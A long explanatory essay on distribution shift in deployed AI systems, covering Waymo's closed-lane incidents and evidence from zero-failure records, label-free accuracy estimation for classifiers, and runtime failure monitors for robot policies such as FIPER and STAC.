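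Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they wouldn't affect its crash statistics even if the statistics included freeways. The DMV's judgement about the danger to road workers in a particular situation is therefore compatible with the 82% figure, which concerns injuries across all the surface streets where Waymo drives.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, as well as the number of incidents. The incident count can rise simply because the fleet drives more. The same problem affects an inquiry into school buses. On 6 November, NHTSA began examining whether a 2025 software update had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. Most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. This is a good reason to investigate,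 but the cars may also have met many more school buses after the update.

The June update didn't stop cars from entering closed lanes. In the LIBERO-Plus simulations, training on altered scenes helped most when the test scenes resembled the training scenes, and a software update could have the same limitation. To find out, Waymo would need to compare the autumn closures with the ones it used to develop and test the update.

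### Whether distribution shift was the cause

A driverless car combines learned components with engineered ones, such as maps and hand-written rules, rather than relying on a single learned policy. Waymo's cars can also request information from remote staff. The fact that an incident happened in unusual conditions therefore doesn't prove that distribution shift caused it.

In the recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If a learned component failed to recognise a closure because the cones stood in an unfamiliar arrangement, that would be much like a classifier failing on a chair lying on its side. But better recognition wouldn't help if a car recognised the closure and entered it anyway because it gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. In Phoenix,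 better advance information about the planned closures might have kept the cars out even if they had misread the signs.

Construction zones aren't necessarily OOD either, because they are common and a company that has driven for years will have recorded many of them. A system can also fail on a familiar type of scene because it never learned to handle such scenes well.

Waymo's engineers could investigate the cause by replaying the recordings and checking whether the software detected the cones, whether the training data contained similar closures, and whether failures become more frequent as closures look less like those in the training data. If the software detected the cones correctly but a hand-written rule then chose the wrong action, research on image classifiers would do little to help fix the problem.

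Other unusual conditions raise the same question. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had to take cars off the road during a blackout in San Francisco because they couldn't cope without working traffic signals. Cars also drove into flooded areas. In a blackout, a car could fail because a dark traffic signal may look unlike the training images, or because it can't work out who goes first at the junction.

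### How rare conditions can cause most failures

An average can hide a failing subset, as Salaudeen and colleagues found with X-rays, and a subset can be very small and still cause most of the failures. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99.9% of cases in familiar conditions and 60% in novel ones, and novel conditions make up 0.5% of cases. Its overall success rate is

0.995 × 99.9% + 0.005 × 60% = 99.7%.

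This is only 0.2 percentage points below its success rate in familiar conditions, yet novel conditions cause two thirds of the failures. The table shows the failures in a million cases and the effect of four changes.

| Change | Failures in familiar conditions | Failures in novel conditions | All failures | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 995 | 2,000 | 2,995 | 99.70% |
| Novel conditions become twice as common | 990 | 4,000 | 4,990 | 99.50% |
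| Half the failure rate in familiar conditions | 498 | 2,000 | 2,498 | 99.75% |
| Half the failure rate in novel conditions | 995 | 1,000 | 1,995 | 99.80% |
| Policy declines every novel case | 995 | 0 | 995 | 99.90% |

Doubling the share of novel conditions raises total failures by about two thirds, even if the policy doesn't change. A taxi company could cause this by expanding to a new city or starting to drive on freeways. Its earlier success rate would then be higher than its current one, even if the company had measured it perfectly.

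In an ordinary test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, about five would be novel. The policy would fail in about two of those and about one familiar case, which is too few failures for a developer to tell whether novel conditions are the main problem or how often the policy fails in them.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real figures for Waymo. The division between familiar and novel conditions is also less clear in practice, because conditions can be unfamiliar to different degrees.

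### Limits on where the cars may drive

The last row of the table shows the value of keeping a policy out of conditions it can't handle. Developers of driverless cars define an operational design domain, the places and conditions in which the system is designed to drive. In California, the DMV must approve it. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, it specifies the domain of a robustness claim, and the company can enforce it by refusing rides outside it.

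An operator of driverless cars can restrict its service, whereas a classifier in the ImageNet surveys must label every image. Waymo often restricts service. In May 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded roads, and a day later it paused freeway rides (SFist, 2026). The November pause was a similar restriction. Restricting service protects people immediately, even before anyone finds the cause of the failure, but passengers lose part of the service.

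Restrictions work best when the company can identify the condition in advance. A map can exclude every freeway, but it can't show a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago. That closure is an unusual situation inside the approved area, and the car has to detect it or learn of it from someone else. Detecting unfamiliar inputs during use is a separate problem with its own methods.

Regulators can also expand the approved area faster than evidence accumulates. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The area had previously covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. Waymo's injury rate was at least 65% below the human rate in all five areas, which offers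 some support for expanding to similar places. It offers much less support for expanding to London and Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left and where Waymo also plans to launch, according to eWeek.

### What zero failures can show

Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta through June 2026. A simple rule shows how much such a clean record proves. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

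(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If there are no failures in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A robot that succeeds in all 50 of its attempts could still fail up to about 6% of the time, and showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

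For cars, each mile can serve as a trial. The next table applies the rule to the three areas, with rates per million miles.

| Area | Upper limit on Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes | Human rate | Crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. In Austin, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is only a little below the human rate. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, and a fleet with the human rate would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes over that distance. Waymo lists all three as a 100% reduction, which is correct for the count but doesn't show how much the strength of the evidence differs between cities.

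The rule also requires independent trials, and cars that run the same software can fail together. Of the 13 closure incidents with dates in the June recall report, 12 happened on two days. If 500 cars pass the same closure safely, that is closer to one successful trial than to 500, because they all met nearly the same scene with the same software. When the rule is used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at closures, n should be the number of different closures.

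The limit applies only to the conditions tested. Miles driven on dry surface streets, however many, establish no limit on the failure rate in snow or on freeways. Even when the trials include novel conditions, those cases accumulate slowly. If they make up 0.5% of the total, a developer needs about 60,000 randomly chosen cases to collect 300 novel ones, and the policy would have to succeed in all 300 to show a failure rate below 1% in novel conditions.

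California's test requirements are small by this standard. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to operate commercially, according to Mishra (2026). With no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on the injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's analysis. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A manufacturer would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show a rate below the human one. The required miles can still expose frequent faults, but a car could complete them without encountering a closed freeway lane.

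## Estimating reliability during use, without labelled data

Once a model is in use, its inputs arrive without labels, so its operator can't measure accuracy by counting errors. The operator of a classifier may still want to estimate its accuracy on a new batch of images. A robot's operator needs to know while an attempt is still under way that it is likely to fail.

### Agreement between classifiers

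Two classifiers agree on an image if they give it the same category, right or wrong, so measuring agreement takes no labels. Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracy on the line holds for a group of neural networks, the agreement between pairs of them also falls on a line. Its slope and intercept closely match those of the accuracy line, so they can be used to estimate accuracy under shift:

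1. Collect several networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on ID images and how often they agree on the unlabelled OOD images.
3. Convert both shares to the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs. Call its slope a and its intercept b.
4. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID images, and calculate

estimated OOD accuracy = Φ(a · probit(ID accuracy) + b),

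where Φ undoes the probit.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of in-distribution (ID) images and 68.2% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and another pair on 90% and 79.5%. On probit-scaled axes, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. A network with 85% ID accuracy then has an estimated OOD accuracy of 73.5%.

Two networks can agree on a wrong answer, so the method relies on an observed regularity. Baek and colleagues thought this regularity was specific to neural networks. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* later showed that it also arises in linear classifiers on normally distributed data, a setting much like the one in which Miller and colleagues derived the accuracy line.

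The estimates are good but not exact when the models' accuracies fall close to a line. Baek and colleagues report an error of at most 2 percentage points in their introduction, but their results include an error of 3.93 points on CIFAR-10.2. The estimates are much weaker on the Camelyon17 tissue slides and the wildlife cameras, where accuracies follow a line only loosely or not at all. Agreement between models tends to scatter in such cases too, so a developer should plot it before trusting the estimate.

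The method also needs several networks that make different mistakes. Many developers now lightly fine-tune one large pre-trained model, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* points out that the resulting copies may be too alike for their agreement to be informative.

### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten label-free estimators on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the models' true accuracies, and counted an estimator as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

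The table shows a selection of methods. The confidence method estimates accuracy as the share of images on which the model's confidence exceeds a learned threshold. The invariance method checks whether the model's answer stays the same after small changes to the image.

| OOD test set | Agreement | Confidence | Invariance | Effective estimators, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 9 |
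| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | 1 |

Agreement exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other estimator. But on Camelyon17 its ranking was closer to reversed than to correct, so a hospital that used it to choose a model would probably have chosen a poor one.

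The high correlations are less impressive than they look. The ten estimators don't include the obvious alternative of ranking models by ID accuracy, which already predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the error. An estimator that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to use a particular model.

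The worst results came from small groups of images in which a spurious correlation does not hold. In a set of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people are women, and the models confidently label blond men as not blond. In such groups, confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation on another dataset by estimating accuracy separately for each category, which creates small groups without a strong spurious correlation. The average correlations there were between 0.64 and 0.79.

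### Changes that unlabelled images can't reveal

Some shifts reduce accuracy in ways that no label-free method can detect. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the input distribution stays the same but random errors corrupt the labels. If a task has two categories and the shift reverses 20% of the right answers at random, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 74%. Its outputs, confidence and agreement with other classifiers don't change, so a label-free method will still estimate 90%. Something similar could happen if a hospital changed its definition of a disease.

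A label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how the shift works. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends stating that assumption first and collecting some labels from the new conditions if nobody can justify the assumption.

Detecting a drop in accuracy may be easier than estimating accuracy itself. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its monitor keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, both in familiar conditions and under shifts that don't make the classifier worse. The monitor isn't guaranteed to catch every harmful shift, though, because no monitor that uses only the inputs could detect the reversed labels.

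### Warning signs in a running policy

Before a policy fails, its observations can become unfamiliar, or its actions can become uncertain or inconsistent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines both warning signs in a monitor called FIPER.

FIPER measures how unfamiliar an observation is by passing the policy's encoding of it through two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs stay close on familiar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones, so FIPER uses the distance between them as the score.

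To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible action sequences for the same observation. It divides the space of gripper positions into cells and, for each future step, calculates the entropy

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of samples in a cell. Suppose there are 32 samples. If half go left of an obstacle and half go right, each half in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If every sample lands in a different cell, it is 5 bits. The variance could be large in both cases, but only the second suggests that the policy doesn't know what to do.

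A policy that predicts ten actions and carries out five will predict the other five again at its next decision, so inconsistency can show up over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a score called STAC that compares the two sets of predictions for the same moments and adds up the differences. The score detects a robot that wavers between plans, but a policy can also change its predictions for a good reason, such as settling on which side of an obstacle to pass.

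These signals don't require examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies the same approach to VLAs. It combines a measure of how far the network's last-layer features lie from the training data with a check on consecutive action sequences.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets one from a small number of successful runs:

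1. Run the policy in familiar conditions until it has succeeded M times, and record the highest score in each successful run.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate δ.
3. Sort the M highest scores from low to high, and use the one in position k as the threshold, where k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 50 runs and δ = 10%, k is 46. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution.

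The lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee depends on the number of calibration runs. With ten runs, it can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, about 9%, because a new run has that chance of scoring higher than all ten. FIPER's and Agia's physical tests both used ten runs but aimed for lower rates.

### FIPER on five tasks

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a recent stretch of the run and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two physical ones, varying conditions such as block size, a chair's starting position or how a rope lay. The warning time in the table is a fraction of the maximum run length.

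| Task | Test runs | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Average | | 91% | 35% | 30% |

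FIPER had the best average accuracy of the monitors in the study, but it raised an alarm in about a third of successful runs. The perfect detection rates on the physical tasks are uncertain. The pretzel task had ten failures, and a monitor that catches only 74% of failures would catch all ten about 5% of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold type and the length of the recent stretch based on results from these same five tasks, so FIPER may do worse on a new task.

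The warning times are measured from the start of the run, and an alarm counts as correct even if the robot has already made the mistake that ruins the attempt, so they don't show how much notice an operator gets. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares when the alarm was raised with when the failure began, which is more informative.

The results in the table also come from a threshold that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. This threshold is set separately for each moment of the run, so every moment brings another chance of a false alarm. With the two kinds of threshold that are covered, FIPER flagged 59% or 72% of failures, depending on the kind, and its warnings came after about 46% of the maximum time instead of 30%.

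Even these thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, against an average target of 5.5%. Römer, Kobras and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies only to familiar conditions, while many of the test runs were OOD. They suspect it also mattered that they had few calibration runs and used the same runs both to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the policy can handle

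An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily one that will cause failure. A new tablecloth may make every image unusual without affecting the robot's grasp.

Monitors that detect unusual images can raise many false alarms, because a policy may still succeed on unusual inputs. In Agia's simulated box-closing task, the policy succeeded in 41% of attempts after the size of the box changed, but three monitors that measured how unusual the images were flagged every attempt. The best version of STAC flagged 99% of failures and only 7% of successes. However, one of the image-based monitors did well when the task was to push a T-shaped object, because the policy failed mostly when its observations were unusual.

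Unfamiliar inputs are most useful as a warning of failure when a policy generalises poorly, and they become less useful as policies learn to cope with more kinds of change.

STAC has the opposite weakness, as it can miss failures when the policy is consistently wrong. On tasks where the robot tended to stall or drift away steadily, it caught only 44% of failures. Agia combined STAC with a vision-language model that used video to assess whether the robot was making progress. Together they caught 93%, while false alarms rose by 7 percentage points. The vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable when the robot has stalled.

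### Disagreement between copies of a policy

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal closer to agreement between classifiers. Many recent VLAs produce actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions in small steps. The network predicts the velocity of each step, meaning its direction and speed.

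The researchers fine-tune a policy twice on the same data in different random orders, then measure how much the two copies' velocities differ:

disagreement = average over s of [s / (1 − s)] · ‖v₁(xₛ, o) − v₂(xₛ, o)‖².

Here s runs from 0 (noise) towards 1 (finished actions), xₛ is the partly formed action sequence, o is the observation, and v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities. If some demonstrations go left around an obstacle and others go right, both copies can learn both routes and still agree. Where the data don't determine what to do, chance differences in training have more influence, as they did on the corrupted images in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments.

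The tests covered a simulated pushing task, the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, and a physical arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Disagreement had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged) of 72%, compared with 64% for the best alternative. It left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 54% and 58% for two monitors based on unfamiliar observations. These averages imply that disagreement caught only about 63% of failures.

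Older signals did badly on these policies. On the physical arm, action entropy and STAC had balanced accuracies between 43% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The study tested FIPER's two scores only separately, so it doesn't show how well they would have done combined.

Running two copies made each decision take about 1.5 times as long. Four copies raised balanced accuracy on the physical arm from 73% to 78% but took 2.5 times as long. A faster version, which adds random noise to a single policy's weights instead of training a second policy, reached 68% and took 1.17 times as long.

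### No guaranteed detection rate

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms in familiar conditions. It does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any failures, even in those conditions, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet the false-alarm limit.

New conditions can also change both rates. A moved camera might raise the unfamiliarity score in every run, so the alarm sounds constantly. Other changes are not visible in the first images. In the pretzel task, twisting the rope around its own axis changed how it bent, but the problem appeared only after the robot had put one end down.

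Guaranteeing a detection rate requires examples of failure, as Agia notes. A developer could calibrate on failed runs in the same way, but the guarantee would cover only failures that arise in similar conditions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) built a monitor that learns from labelled failures and sets limits on both missed failures and false alarms. On tasks absent from its training, the limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. This is a large improvement, but the limits are still not guaranteed on new tasks.

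*SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate failure detectors under the original conditions, and studies whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes helps. That should work best when the alterations resemble the change the robot meets, as with training on altered scenes in LIBERO-Plus. For a known new site, a more direct option is to run supervised trials there. Successful trials restore the limit on false alarms at that site, and failed trials show what the monitor misses.

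### After an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is doing. An arm above an empty table can usually stop. A robot carrying a full pan may need to put it down first, and a car on a freeway can't safely stop in its lane. A backup controller also should not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If glare has blinded the camera, a second policy that uses the same camera may fail too.

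False alarms make these choices harder. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of runs, and its monitor has FIPER's average rates, flagging 91% of failures and 35% of successes. In 1,000 runs, it flags about 46 of the 50 failures and 332 of the 950 successes, so only 12% of its alarms are correct. Even if stopping always prevents the harm, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only when a failure is more than about seven times as harmful as a needless stop. That could easily be true of a surgical robot but is less likely for one that sorts parcels. If the policy failed in half of its runs, 72% of the alarms would be correct, so a more reliable policy needs a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate.

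Bhatt and colleagues' monitor predicts the type of failure, which would help a robot choose a response. But most of this evidence shows how well alarms predict the outcome of a run, not how often acting on them would have prevented a failure. Interrupting a run also carries a risk. If the demonstrations contain no pauses, a robot that resumes after a false alarm may start from a situation it has never seen.

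If a robot can wait, it is safer for it to ask a person for help and keep the demonstration for later training. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues used disagreement to choose which tasks and starting positions to demonstrate. After 150 new demonstrations, their physical robot averaged 47% task success, 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with other ways of choosing. They measured disagreement on the first images, before the robot moved, so an operator could also use it to decide whether to start a task.
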